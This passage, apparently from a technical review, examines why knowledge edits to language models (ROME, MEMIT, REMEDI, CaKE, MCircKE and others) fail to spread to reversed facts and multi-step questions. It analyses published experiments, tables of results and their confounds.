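Models with one-way attention can, though, store the reversed association as a separate fact whose subject is Hartford. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* therefore goes too far in concluding that they cannot natively express reversed associations. BAKE depends on models storing such facts, because its filter requires them to name London when asked for the capital of England.

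Models trained on a fact in both directions still seem to store each direction separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden words and tested them on four reversal benchmarks. The models reversed a fact only if training had required them to predict its first entity as well as its second. Measurements of the internal vectors suggested that the successful models had stored the two directions as separate entries. The models learned these facts in training, not through edits, but separate entries would explain why an edit to one direction doesn't change the other.

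### A representation that works in both directions

A model might avoid the problem if it represented an entity the same way whether it was reading the entity's name or about to produce it. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) conjectures that transformers don't do this, and finds that they can learn reversal when their inputs are abstract concepts. The conjecture fits ROME, whose search makes the model more likely to output "Hartford" but need not change the vector the model builds when it reads "Hartford".

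Kim and colleagues looked for a representation that does support reversal. They trained models with 206 million parameters on facts about 1,000 invented families of ten people each, written in the form "Emily Scott Wall husband Curtis Scott Wall". The facts covered eight relations: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. For half the families, they left out every fact about who someone's father or mother was. The models had to work these out from facts such as "Cody's daughter is Jamie", using what the other families showed about how the relations fit together.

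They trained 27 models with different random seeds and different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights during training. All 27 learned the training facts perfectly. With little weight decay, the models did badly on the missing parents. With more weight decay, some got nearly all of them right and others still failed. A model that only knows which family a person belongs to would get about a third of them right, because each family has three fathers and three mothers.

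To find out what the successful models had learned, Kim and colleagues tested whether a simple formula could tell true facts from false ones using the models' internal vectors:

score = sᵀ M_r o

Here s and o are the vectors at the last tokens of two names, taken from the same layer, and M_r is a matrix for the relation r. The score should be 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it is false. The formula is *bilinear*, meaning it is linear in s and linear in o.

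In a small example with invented numbers, Ana is (1, 0) and Ben is (0, 1). The matrix for "husband" has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). The score for Ben as Ana's husband is 1, and the score for Ana as Ben's husband is 0. Turning the matrix on its side, so that its rows become its columns, gives a score of 1 for Ana as Ben's wife. This works for any vectors, because

sᵀ M_r o = oᵀ M_rᵀ s

A model with this structure doesn't need a separate entry for the reversed fact. It can also chain relations by multiplying their matrices. For example, a father is a mother's husband, so the product of the "mother" and "husband" matrices should pick out fathers.

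To estimate each matrix, Kim and colleagues solved

minimize ½‖X_r − A M_r Aᵀ‖² + ½λ‖M_r‖²

Each row of A is one person's vector, and X_r is a table with a 1 for every pair of people who have the relation and a 0 for every other pair. The second term keeps the matrix's entries small. They fitted the matrices on 125 families and tested them on 125 others, so memorizing people couldn't produce good test results.

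In models that had learned to reverse, the formula's accuracy at identifying the right person peaked at more than 95%, in layers 6 to 9 of 12. Linear maps like those Hernandez and colleagues fitted, and a method that adds a fixed vector for each relation, did little or no better than chance. In models that hadn't learned to reverse, all three methods mostly did poorly.

The tests of reversal and chaining are more convincing than the high accuracy alone. Kim and colleagues transposed the "husband" matrix and used it to find wives, without fitting it to any facts about wives. They did the same for wives and husbands, and for sisters and brothers, and they multiplied pairs of matrices to find fathers, mothers, sons and daughters. The transposed and multiplied matrices worked well in the same middle layers of the successful model, but at no layer of the unsuccessful one.

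### Editing the family models

Kim and colleagues then made 50 separate edits to each model. Each edit gave one woman a new husband from her own family. For example, in one family, Debra is married to Gary, and Justin is married to Veronica. The table shows what should follow if Justin becomes Debra's husband. This edit is made up, but the people and their original relations come from the training data.

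| Question | Before the edit | If the edit carries through |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Debra's husband? (the edit) | Gary | Justin |
| Who is Justin's wife? | Veronica | Debra |
| Who is Henry's father? | Gary | Justin |
| Who is Justin's son? | Kyle | Henry |

Instead of using ROME, they fine-tuned the output matrix of one MLP on the new sentence until the loss fell below 0.2, and repeated this for each of the 12 layers. Nearly every edit succeeded on the edited fact itself, whether or not the model had the bilinear structure. Models with the structure usually also applied the change to all three kinds of dependent question, while models without it almost always failed to. Models with the structure also kept more of their unrelated facts.

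Kim and colleagues plot the three kinds of question separately but summarize them with an average. Across models, the best accuracy of the bilinear formula explained 93.9% of the variation in this average. However, most of the models either had the structure or lacked it, and two well-separated groups can produce a figure this high without any relationship inside either group. Models with more weight decay were also more likely to have the structure, and weight decay could help edits spread in some other way. A better comparison would use only models with the same weight decay that ended up in different groups by chance.

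The names may also have made reversal easier than it would be in ordinary text. Everyone in a family shares a middle name and a surname, so "Debra Francis Barton" and "Justin Francis Barton" end in the same tokens. An edit that acts on Debra's name could also affect Justin's, whereas "Spain" and "Hartford" share no tokens. This can't be the main reason for the success, since the models without the structure had the same names and failed.

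Edits worked best in layers 1 to 4, before the layers where the bilinear structure was clearest. Kim and colleagues suggest that an edit should change the entity's representation while the model is still building it, so that later layers use the new version. ROME and MEMIT also edit fairly early layers, so edit depth is unlikely to be the main reason they fail.

The experiment shows that an edit to one matrix can also change what the model says about other facts. How far the change spreads depends partly on how the later layers process it.

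### Facts with similar gradients

Pretrained models don't come with a list of their facts and relations, so researchers have looked for more general ways to predict where an edit will spread. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, compared gradients. The gradient of a fact lists how much the probability of its answer would change if each weight in the model changed slightly. Their measure is the cosine between the gradients of two facts, x and y:

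GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(a_x | q_x), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

Let x and y be two questions, each paired with the unedited model's answer. Each question's gradient is the direction in weight space that raises the probability of its answer fastest. If a small edit moves the weights along x's gradient, the probability of y's answer rises when the two gradients point the same way and hardly changes when they are perpendicular.

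For a single MLP output matrix, the chain rule connects this measure to the keys. If only one token position matters in each question, the dot product of the two gradients is

(g_x · g_y)(k_x · k_y)

The k's are the keys at those positions, and each g is the direction in which the MLP's output would have to move to make the answer more probable. A change spreads to another fact only if both parts are large, which means that the keys match and the two answers need the output to move in similar directions. The change doesn't spread to a reversed question because Hartford's key doesn't match Spain's. It can also fail to spread to a question about where other countries keep their embassies in Spain. The keys match in that case, but the direction that makes "Hartford" more probable as the capital isn't the same as the one that makes it more probable as the home of embassies.

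Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B with ROME and MEMIT and tested them on RippleEdits questions whose answers should change. Gradient similarity correlated with better answers, by as much as 0.85. The results fell into two clusters, which they think correspond to successful and unsuccessful edits. If so, the correlation partly reflects whether the edit worked. They found no significant correlation for questions whose answers should stay the same.

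Two facts can have similar gradients without being logically consistent. Three kinds of error show this, with examples from an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria.

- **Negation.** The model completes "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for a fact and its negation are very similar, so the edit spreads to a sentence that it should make false.
- **Over-rippling.** Asked what language DiCaprio speaks, the model answers "Syria" instead of "Arabic". On questions like this one, the edit's new object has a more similar gradient than the right answer does.
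- **Other languages.** In Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, an edit in one language often fails in the other, and the gradients have almost nothing in common.

Over-rippling is the same mistake as answering "China" when asked for the currency of Thierry Mugler's home country. The study's abstract links all three errors to very low similarity, but negation fails because the similarity is high. In each case, the edit spreads to anything that uses similar weights, even if it doesn't follow from the new fact.

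All of this evidence is correlational, as Qin and colleagues say. They didn't change the similarity between two facts to see whether edits then spread differently.

### Similar vectors and nearby keys

*CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure that needs no gradients. It is the cosine between two facts' residual stream vectors, taken before any edit at the last subject token of each fact, in the last of the layers that locate-then-edit methods usually change.

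The measure was tested on 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and another fact for each of three models. After ROME edits, the measure's rank correlation with the change in the log-probability of the other fact's answer was 0.71 to 0.80, compared with 0.31 to 0.54 for gradient similarity. The pattern was the same for four other editing methods.

This doesn't make the similarity measure a better guide to whether dependent facts will follow. Baser and colleagues measured the size of each change and ignored its direction, so an edit that ruined an answer counted the same as one that correctly updated it. They also chose the pairs to cover a wide range of change sizes, which tends to produce higher correlations than a random sample would. And because the vector at the end of the subject depends only on the text up to that point, "Spain's language is" and "Spain's embassies are in" both get a similarity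 of exactly 1 to "Spain's capital is", even though an edit to the capital should change only the answer about embassies.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, separate the two kinds of answer. On RippleEdits questions, ROME-edited GPT-J correctly updated 60.5% of the facts that should have changed, but it also altered 65.9% of the facts that should have stayed the same. (The first figure is far higher than the scores on reasoning chains in other studies, so it evidently covers easier cases.)

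They then grouped the edits by how close the edited fact's key was to the keys of related facts. For facts that should stay the same, closer keys went with more damage. For facts that should change, moderately close keys went with more correct updates, but very close keys could go with fewer when the related facts needed different answers.

The reason is partly mathematical. For any two keys, an output matrix Ŵ must satisfy

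‖Ŵk₁ − Ŵk₂‖ ≤ ‖Ŵ‖ ‖k₁ − k₂‖

where ‖Ŵ‖ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. If the keys are nearly the same, the values must be too, unless the matrix is very large. So a key close enough to receive the whole edit is also too close to receive anything different, which is the same constraint that makes edits to one subject collide. An update that follows from the edit but needs its own value can't come from this matrix alone. Later layers have to produce it.

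Huang and colleagues also found that edits more often spread correctly between facts whose weights had tended to change together in pretraining. The clearest sign of damage was a dense cluster of facts that should have stayed the same. They call these patterns correlational too, because they did not experimentally vary the groups of facts.

### Edits that break the structure

ROME edits broke the rings that Nishi and colleagues found in their artificial world, a result they call *representation shattering*. If structure helps an edit to spread, those rings should have been ideal for spreading one.

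The damage depended heavily on how far an edit moved an answer around its circle. These figures are for direct questions about a circle the edit wasn't meant to affect.

| Places the answer moved | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 points |
| 2 | −66.7 points |
| 3 | −75.5 points |
| 4 | −75.4 points |

In edits that corrected a mistake, the distortion of the vectors explained about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. Nishi and colleagues treat the distance of an edit as a rough way to control distortion, and argue that distortion probably causes the loss, though they don't claim proof. But an edit over a longer distance may also require a larger weight change, which could lower accuracy for other reasons. MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit showed the same relationship between distance and distortion.

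The family models and the ring model both had structure that supported inference, and their edits ended very differently. At least three differences could explain this:

- **The editor.** Kim and colleagues fine-tuned gently and stopped early. ROME solves for a value that gives the new object a high probability, and forces the matrix to return it.
- **The edit.** Giving Debra a new husband changes only a handful of other facts. Moving one entity's neighbor in a ring of 2,048 leaves no consistent ring unless many others move as well.
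- **The model.** The ring model had two layers, so few layers remained after the edit to turn a local change into a consistent one. The family models had 12.

Running ROME on the family models would test the first explanation directly. If ROME changed the husband but not the wife, the edit would be mainly at fault. If it changed both, ROME's failures in ordinary language models would have more to do with how those models store their facts. Kim and colleagues cite the shattering result as a reason to think that structure alone isn't enough, and that an editor also has to preserve that structure.

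### From synthetic models to pretrained ones

Neither result transfers easily. The MEMIT edits that distorted the ring of months in Llama 3 8B also lowered the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a general reasoning benchmark, and the score fell further as the edits moved the answers further. But these effects took dozens of related false edits, and a single change to Spain's capital is a much smaller disturbance.

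It is still unknown whether pretrained models have bilinear structure, and Kim and colleagues doubt that any one structure covers everything a model knows. Their training data was unusually favorable because it listed each person's relatives in a fixed form, usually with the reversed facts in the same document, and repeated every family in 1,000 different orders. Ordinary text mentions most facts in passing and in only one direction.

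Editing results suggest that pretrained models mostly lack the structure, at least for the relations in BAKE. In the successful family models, using fine-tuning to edit a fact also changed the reversed fact. In LLaMA-3 8B, fine-tuning changed 96.41% of the edited facts, but the model answered only 0.26% of the reversed questions correctly. The fine-tuning setups differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but because fine-tuning fails too, the problem is probably not specific to ROME.

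Evidence from linear maps supports the same conclusion. Hernandez and colleagues found that such maps reproduced GPT-J's answers for about half of the relations they tested. A linear map from countries to capitals gives no direct way back from capitals to countries. In the family experiments, accurate linear maps appeared only in some of the models that couldn't reverse facts, and only for some relations. If pretrained models rely on such maps, they are more like those models than the ones that could reverse facts.

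Good performance on unedited facts doesn't show whether a model stores a fact once or separately for each direction. A pretrained model may correctly state both that Paris is the capital of France and that France's capital is Paris because both statements appeared many times in its training data. Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs of separate entries even in models trained to recall facts in both directions.

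A better test would fit bilinear matrices for several relations in one pretrained model and check whether the transpose of each matrix identifies the reversed relation for new entities. Marriage would be a good candidate, since text often names the spouses in either order. The test would then edit facts from each relation, using pairs of entities whose names share no tokens. If this structure determines whether edits reverse, they should reverse more often for relations whose matrices work in both directions, even with the same editor, layer and model.

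## Do edits aimed at other components spread further?

ROME and MEMIT change early-to-middle MLPs, act through the key at the subject's last token, limit each edit to a very simple change in the weights, and work from one statement of the fact. Any of these choices could be the reason their edits don't spread. Other methods drop one or more of these choices, so their results can help separate the explanations. None is a clean test, because most also train on more text or change far more weights than ROME does.

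### Training the MLPs that look facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, edited Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B with ordinary gradient descent, but updated only a chosen set of weights. One set was the MLPs that add facts to the subject's vector during enrichment. To find these MLPs, they trained a simple classifier at each layer to read an athlete's sport from the model's internal vector, using 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. They chose the layers where the classifier's accuracy rose quickly, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models.

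CounterFact has too many possible answers for a classifier like this, so for its facts Guo and colleagues first looked for the attention heads and MLPs that directly favour the right answer over a wrong one. They then looked for the MLPs that most affect the answer through those components.

They compared these lookup MLPs with equally large sets of components chosen at random, by causal tracing, or by attribution patching, a faster approximation of causal tracing. They also trained all the MLPs or the whole model. Training rewarded the model for giving the new answers for 16 or 64 facts at once, giving correct answers for other facts, and predicting ordinary text well.

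Nearly every edited model gave the new answers in the training format, but the models differed much more on multiple-choice questions. When the edits assigned athletes to the wrong sport, models with edited lookup MLPs picked the new sport more often than models edited anywhere else, by more than 40%.

In a related experiment, the training made models stop giving basketball as any player's sport. The table shows how often they still gave it.

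| Weights trained | Training format | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |

The edit guided by causal tracing spreads least, but it hadn't fully worked even in the training format. Editing the whole model is a fairer comparison, and the lookup MLPs have a much smaller advantage in that comparison.

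Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then tested them on the other half. One athlete's sport gives no information about another's, so any recovery should come from knowledge that the edit left behind. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the knowledge tested after edits placed by causal tracing, and about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. Several other placements, including random components and the whole model, did nearly as well as the lookup MLPs on this test.

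Finally, they trained classifiers on unedited athletes and applied them to the edited ones. After edits placed by causal tracing, the classifiers could still decode the true sport almost perfectly in early layers. After edits to the lookup MLPs, the classifiers decoded the true sport least often and the new one earliest. Part of this difference is expected, because causal tracing mostly selected later MLPs in Gemma-7B, and an edit can't change the vectors in earlier layers. Even so, the result shows that an edit can change what a classifier decodes from inside the model as well as the final answer.

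Yao and colleagues applied ROME to layer 5 of Llama-3-8B, in the middle of the range that Guo and colleagues found. Edits to the MLPs there can evidently survive a change of format, so the weakness may lie in ROME's update and not in the MLPs. ROME adds a rank-one change to a single matrix, whereas Guo and colleagues trained several whole MLPs, which contained about 1.1 billion weights in one of the CounterFact experiments. The number of prompts seems less important, since the sports edits also used a single wording.

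This argument has two weaknesses. Guo and colleagues edited many facts together while also training on facts that should stay the same, which trained the model to distinguish them. They also didn't test reasoning chains, so their edits may be more robust without spreading any further.

### Writing an attribute into the entity's vector

*Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* introduced REMEDI, the method behind the example of John, the oboe and the concert hall. REMEDI changes no weights. While the model runs, it replaces the vector h at the entity's last token with

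h + W h_attr + b

Here h_attr is the model's average vector for a phrase such as "plays the oboe". The matrix W and vector b are the same for every entity and attribute within a task, and training adjusts them so that the edited model gives a chosen continuation.

The most relevant test used common nouns and the features that people associate with them. A REMEDI edit might add "is made of metal" to "olive", and the test measured whether related features, such as being shiny, became more probable. In GPT-J, the probability of related features rose by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with only 0.4 points when the same statement was put in the prompt. Random features rose by 0.2 points under REMEDI. The noun's original features rose by 0.5 points on average, but some became much more probable and others much less so, perhaps because some conflict with the added feature, as being edible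 conflicts with being made of metal.

So later layers use the entity's vector when they process other statements about it, and shifting it in the right way can change related answers. This supports the narrow-mapping account's claim that the representation is shared. It also suggests that ROME's edits fail to spread partly because of what they write into that representation.

The main confound is the training data. For each pair of related features, REMEDI learned to add one and raise the probability of the other. It may therefore add "shiny" to the vector along with "made of metal", so that later layers don't have to infer it. The test used new pairs, but probably many of the same features.

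The CounterFact version of REMEDI avoids this problem because its training target was the new object itself. After an edit that changed Leonhard Euler's field to opera, GPT-J described him as a composer who was born in Venice and studied in Rome. The edit didn't mention Italy, but the association between opera and Italy is the same kind that led a model to place Messi in Shanghai. After another edit placed Wiener schnitzel in Japan, GPT-J described it as an anime series.

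REMEDI didn't beat ROME on a broader measure either, scoring 33.6 to ROME's 43.0. This measure compares the edited model's text with Wikipedia articles about other entities that have the new attribute.

REMEDI also requires knowing where the entity appears. It couldn't help with the Barcelona question unless an experimenter first found the position and layer where the model represents Spain.

### Fine-tuning without choosing a component

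If edits spread poorly only because of which component ROME changes, training that can change many layers should spread them better. Researchers often do this kind of training with LoRA, which freezes each original weight matrix and trains a low-rank addition to it.

The table gives accuracy on single facts and on *MQuAKE* chains. The first two rows are from Yang and colleagues, who used ordinary fine-tuning, and the others are from Yao and colleagues, who used LoRA.

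| Model | Single facts | Chains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 98.4% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 24.9% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 66.0% | 27.6% |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 93.1% | 53.2% |

The scores in the first two rows are surprisingly low. Yang and colleagues let the models write out their reasoning and kept only chains that the unedited models could almost always answer, so a model that recalls 98% of the new facts should score far higher than 3.5%. The fine-tuning probably damaged the model's ability to work through the steps, so these scores are weak evidence about how a new fact spreads inside the model.

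The 70-billion-parameter model did much better, answering more chains after editing than the unedited model had answered with its original facts (34.7%). LoRA often failed to teach the two 7-to-8-billion-parameter models even the single facts. Its poor results on smaller models may therefore reflect model size and training settings as much as fine-tuning in general.

Still, fine-tuning leaves a large gap between scores on facts and on chains in every row except the Qwen2.5 one, where it barely taught the facts. An explanation that applies only to MLP edits at the subject's last token can't account for this. But results from *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* suggest that fine-tuning and ROME fail for different reasons. Plain fine-tuning was right 81% to 89% of the time on two-step questions that end in the edited object, but only about 30% of the time when an unedited step followed the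 edited one.

PMET showed the opposite pattern on GPT-J. In the Spain example, fine-tuning usually gets the Barcelona question right and the mayor question wrong, while PMET gets the Barcelona question wrong and often gets the mayor question right.

The third claim of the narrow-mapping account predicts the high score on questions like the Barcelona one. Fine-tuning can change the later layers, where the model looks up the second fact, whereas PMET's edit stops before them. The low score on the mayor question needs another explanation. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* proposes that fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the new object as an answer, but not to represent it as an entity that a later step can read. That explanation would apply equally well to ROME, whose search also rewards only the output.

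### Training the model to use the new fact

Yao and colleagues designed CaKE after studying why unedited models fail on chains when they know both facts. Using Patchscopes on LLaMA-3 8B, they detected the bridge entity at the end of the prompt in 67.8% of the chains that the model answered correctly. They detected it in only 17.7% of the chains whose bridge entity and second fact the model could never combine. Copying the vector from the end of the first-step phrase to the end of the prompt often repaired these failures. In other chains, the bridge entity reached the end of the prompt but the model didn't use it, and back-patching worked better.

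CaKE therefore trains on tasks that force the model to use the new fact in more than one place. For the Spain edit, they might look like this:

- **Reaching the fact from a clue.** The prompt colours Spain green and two other countries red and blue on a map, then asks for the capital of the green country.
- **Continuing from the new object.** The prompt says that a guidebook describes Hartford on page 6 and another city on page 72, then asks which page describes the capital of Spain.

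The training text also includes the fact itself and several paraphrases. Because colours and page numbers are arbitrary, the tasks don't teach the real-world facts that the benchmark's chains need. CaKE then trains LoRA additions to the MLPs in every layer, going over the data 40 to 60 times.

On one *MQuAKE* dataset, CaKE raised LLaMA-3 8B's chain accuracy from 27.0% to 57.3%, whereas ROME lowered it. CaKE also raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 40.7% to 61.4%, while ROME reduced it to 10.7%. CaKE's training used only two-step tasks, but accuracy also improved on chains of three and four steps.

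CaKE changes only MLPs, so its success is further evidence that MLPs can hold a fact in a usable form. The result also supports the explanation that an edit has to reach several depths and that the model needs practice using the fact at each of them, but it doesn't show which matters more. CaKE did much better than LoRA, but it also trained on more varied text. A fair test would give LoRA the same amount of text without the reasoning tasks. LoRA also recalled single facts poorly, so CaKE's advantage might be smaller against a better-tuned baseline.

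Other studies have found smaller gains. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* tested Qwen2.5-7B on a later version of the same dataset, and CaKE scored 35.4%, slightly below ROME's 39.0%. Yao and colleagues had reported 63.1% for CaKE and 8.8% for ROME on that version, using the instruction-tuned model. The editing methods alone can't explain a difference this large.

CaKE also scored about the same as plain fine-tuning when an unedited step followed the edited one. This is surprising, because the guidebook task is supposed to train that skill. One possible reason is that the model only has to recall that Spain's capital is Hartford, since the guidebook prompt supplies the page number. To answer the question about the mayor, the model must also recall a fact about Hartford.

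### Editing early and late layers together

Another test is to move a targeted edit to a different part of the model. Yao and colleagues compared ROME with WISE, an editor that adds a second set of weights to a late MLP and uses them when the input resembles an edited fact.

| Model | Editor | Edited fact is first step | Edited fact is second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | ROME | 16.7% | 7.8% |
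| LLaMA-3 8B | WISE | 49.9% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 10.6% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WISE | 8.3% | 33.6% |

As with IFMET, editing late layers helps most when the model looks up the fact in late layers. WISE's good score on first-step edits in LLaMA-3 is harder to explain if early and late lookups are strictly separate.

ACE, from Yang and colleagues, edits both ends. It ranks MLP neurons by two measures. "Value" neurons directly raise the probability of the answer, while "query" neurons activate the value neurons. ACE then uses PMET's method to edit the layers where each kind is most important, first the value layers and then the query layers. In GPT-J, the listed settings are layers 3 to 8 for queries and 26 to 28 for values. The early group is the same as PMET's usual range, so on this description ACE is roughly PMET with a second edit near the output. (Elsewhere the paper places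 GPT-J's query layers at 16 to 18, so the exact procedure isn't clear.)

| Model | Editor | Single facts | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | PMET | 81.6% | 37.0% |
| GPT-J | ACE | 99.8% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | PMET | 75.6% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | ACE | 99.4% | 58.2% |

The number of edited layers doesn't explain ACE's gain over PMET. When Yang and colleagues edited as many layers with PMET as with ACE, PMET's chain scores rose by only about one point on GPT-J and even less on Qwen3-8B. Leaving out ACE's two most important value layers cut its chain score to 34.0% on GPT-J and 34.7% on Qwen3-8B. Leaving out the three most important query layers lowered it less, to 38.8% and 45.3%.

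These results are weaker evidence than they seem that the old fact survives in later layers, because better recall of single facts could be enough to raise the chain score. The evaluation prompts contain worked examples that spell out every intermediate step, and a model that does the same turns a chain into a series of direct questions. If a chain contains two edited facts and the model recalls them independently, PMET's 81.6% single-fact recall on GPT-J gives a 67% chance of recalling both, while ACE's 99.8% gives nearly 100%.

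The layer-removal results have the same problem, because removing layers also made the edits less successful. Removing ACE's two most important value layers lowered its single-fact score on Qwen3-8B from 99.4% to 71.9%. Yang and colleagues did test GPT-J without worked examples, and its chain score fell only to 42.1%. The examples therefore probably didn't produce the whole gain, but the model could still have written out steps without being shown how.

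### Finding and training a reasoning circuit

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* introduced MCircKE, which doesn't decide in advance whether to edit MLPs or attention. It treats the model as a network whose nodes are MLPs and the matrices inside attention heads. A connection runs from one node to another if the output of the first contributes to the input of the second. The method then looks for the connections that matter most for a particular chain:

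1. **Write two prompts.** One asks for the head of state of the country of which Fernando Santos is a citizen. The other is the same except that it names Lionel Messi.
2. **Score every connection.** Multiply the difference in its signal between the two prompts by its average effect on the loss along the way from one prompt to the other.
3. **Keep the strongest connections.** The circuit contains the top 4,000 in GPT-2 Large, 10,000 in GPT-2 XL and 5,000 in GPT-J.
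4. **Train only that circuit.** Add LoRA matrices to the components it contains and fine-tune them on the new fact.

The score for a connection e is

φ(e) ≈ (x_clean − x_corrupt) × average of ∂L/∂x

where x is the signal that the connection carries and L is the loss. The average covers five points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the signal rises from 0.5 to 2 and the five gradients are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.4, so the score is 0.6. Using only the last gradient would give 0.15, because a component that is already fully active responds little to a further small change, however much it contributes.

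### Bridge heads and final-answer heads

A separate experiment on GPT-2 Large measured what individual attention heads do. For each of 100 chains, it ran the corrupted prompt, restored one head's output from the clean run, and calculated

effect = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the model's preference for the correct answer over the corrupted one. If the preference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and −0.8 after restoring a head, that head's effect is 0.05, or 5%.

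Every head got two scores, one for producing the bridge entity (Portugal) and one for producing the final answer (Portugal's head of state). Of the 720 heads, 54 had an average effect of at least 1% on either. Fourteen of these affected the bridge entity more than twice as much as the final answer, nine did the opposite, and 31 contributed substantially to both. The median layer was 23 out of 36 for the bridge heads and 31 for the final-answer heads. A difference this large would arise in less than 2% of random reassignments.

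This fits the idea that a chain needs later components than a single fact does. An edit to an early MLP leaves all these heads unchanged, so they must still carry the new object into the second step. However, the bridge score came from a separate question about Santos's country, so a "bridge head" is one that helps answer the first step when it is asked directly. The experiment doesn't show that the same head carries Portugal through the two-step question, and more than half of the important heads don't fit clearly into either group.

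### Does the circuit explain MCircKE's success?

The table compares MCircKE with other methods on *MQuAKE*. In each pair of scores, the first is for single facts and the second is for chains.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 52.9% / 25.6% | 47.6% / 9.8% | 35.9% / 31.2% |
| ROME | 61.5% / 12.5% | 52.5% / 23.2% | 85.8% / 39.0% |
| CaKE | 76.7% / 40.5% | 85.3% / 56.3% | 84.5% / 35.4% |
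| MCircKE | 73.9% / 49.0% | 85.2% / 59.3% | 87.9% / 46.2% |

MCircKE does best on chains in all three models. It leads ROME by 37 points on GPT-2 XL but by only 7 on Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the published analysis also uses GPT-2 models, which are small and date from 2019.

MCircKE trains its weights only on the single fact, so extra reasoning text can't explain its advantage over LoRA. Adding CaKE's training data raised GPT-2 XL's chain score only from 49.0% to 49.4%. But MCircKE does use multi-step text to find the circuit, because its clean prompt joins the original facts of the case into a chain. The prompt doesn't reveal the new answer, but it does provide advance information about which kind of reasoning the edit should support, which ROME and LoRA don't get.

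An experiment on 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large varied which part of the model to train.

| Part trained | Single facts | Chains |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Whole model | 61.4% | 39.3% |
| All MLPs | 58.9% | 26.0% |
| Random connections | 26.4% | 15.1% |

The random set had as many connections as the circuit, but it isn't a very informative control because training it taught the model only about a quarter of the single facts, so it could hardly have done well on chains. Training the whole model or only the MLPs gave similar results on single facts, but training the whole model scored 13 points higher on chains. This suggests that adapting attention helps a new fact to spread. Training only the circuit gave better results than training the whole model on both measures, so the improvement did not come from changing more weights.

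Another comparison varied the size of the circuit. With only 100 to 300 connections, GPT-2 Large recalled about 62% of the single facts but answered only about 25% of four-step questions. Accuracy on chained questions levelled off at around 2,000 connections. A small part of the model is evidently enough to change its answers to direct questions, as expected under the narrow-mapping account.

A stronger control would train a circuit from a different chain, or one from the single-fact question. The circuits for 200 cases overlapped far more than random sets of the same size, so a circuit from an unrelated chain might work nearly as well. If it did, MCircKE's success would come from training weights that are generally good to train, rather than from repairing the route that one fact takes.

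### Chains that end in the edited object

All these methods are also hard to score because the answer to a test question can appear in the edit itself. In one *MQuAKE* dataset, *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* found that 241 of 300 two-step test questions for a Qwen model had the edited object as their final answer. A model that has only become more likely to say "Hartford" can get such a question right without reasoning. The problem is milder in RippleEdits, where *PropMEND* (2025), which trains a separate network to produce edits that spread, found that 31.9% of the answers to test questions about consequences appeared word for word in the edit.

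MCircKE's scores give some reason to suspect this kind of shortcut. After editing, GPT-2 XL answered 64.8% of two-step questions correctly. Unedited GPT-J, which is four times as large, answered only 40.5% of *MQuAKE* questions correctly in Zhong and colleagues' tests. The question sets and scoring differ, but it would be odd if one edit made a small model better at reasoning than a much larger one.

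*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* repeated edits across several layers, which raised chain scores but also spread the new object to neighbouring subjects. The checks for side effects in MCircKE wouldn't detect this kind of spread, because they used two general benchmarks, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. MCircKE changed scores on these by less than 0.3 points, but an edited model could name Hartford as the capital of France without scoring lower on either.

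Questions where another step follows the edited fact are a better test, because the new object is then usually the wrong answer. MCircKE reports some evidence from edits of this kind. The new bridge entity's median rank in the logit lens at the final layer went from 1,072 before editing to 34 after. The new fact had clearly entered the computation, but a high rank at the final layer could also mean that the bridge entity, such as "Hartford", was competing with the correct answer, the name of its mayor.
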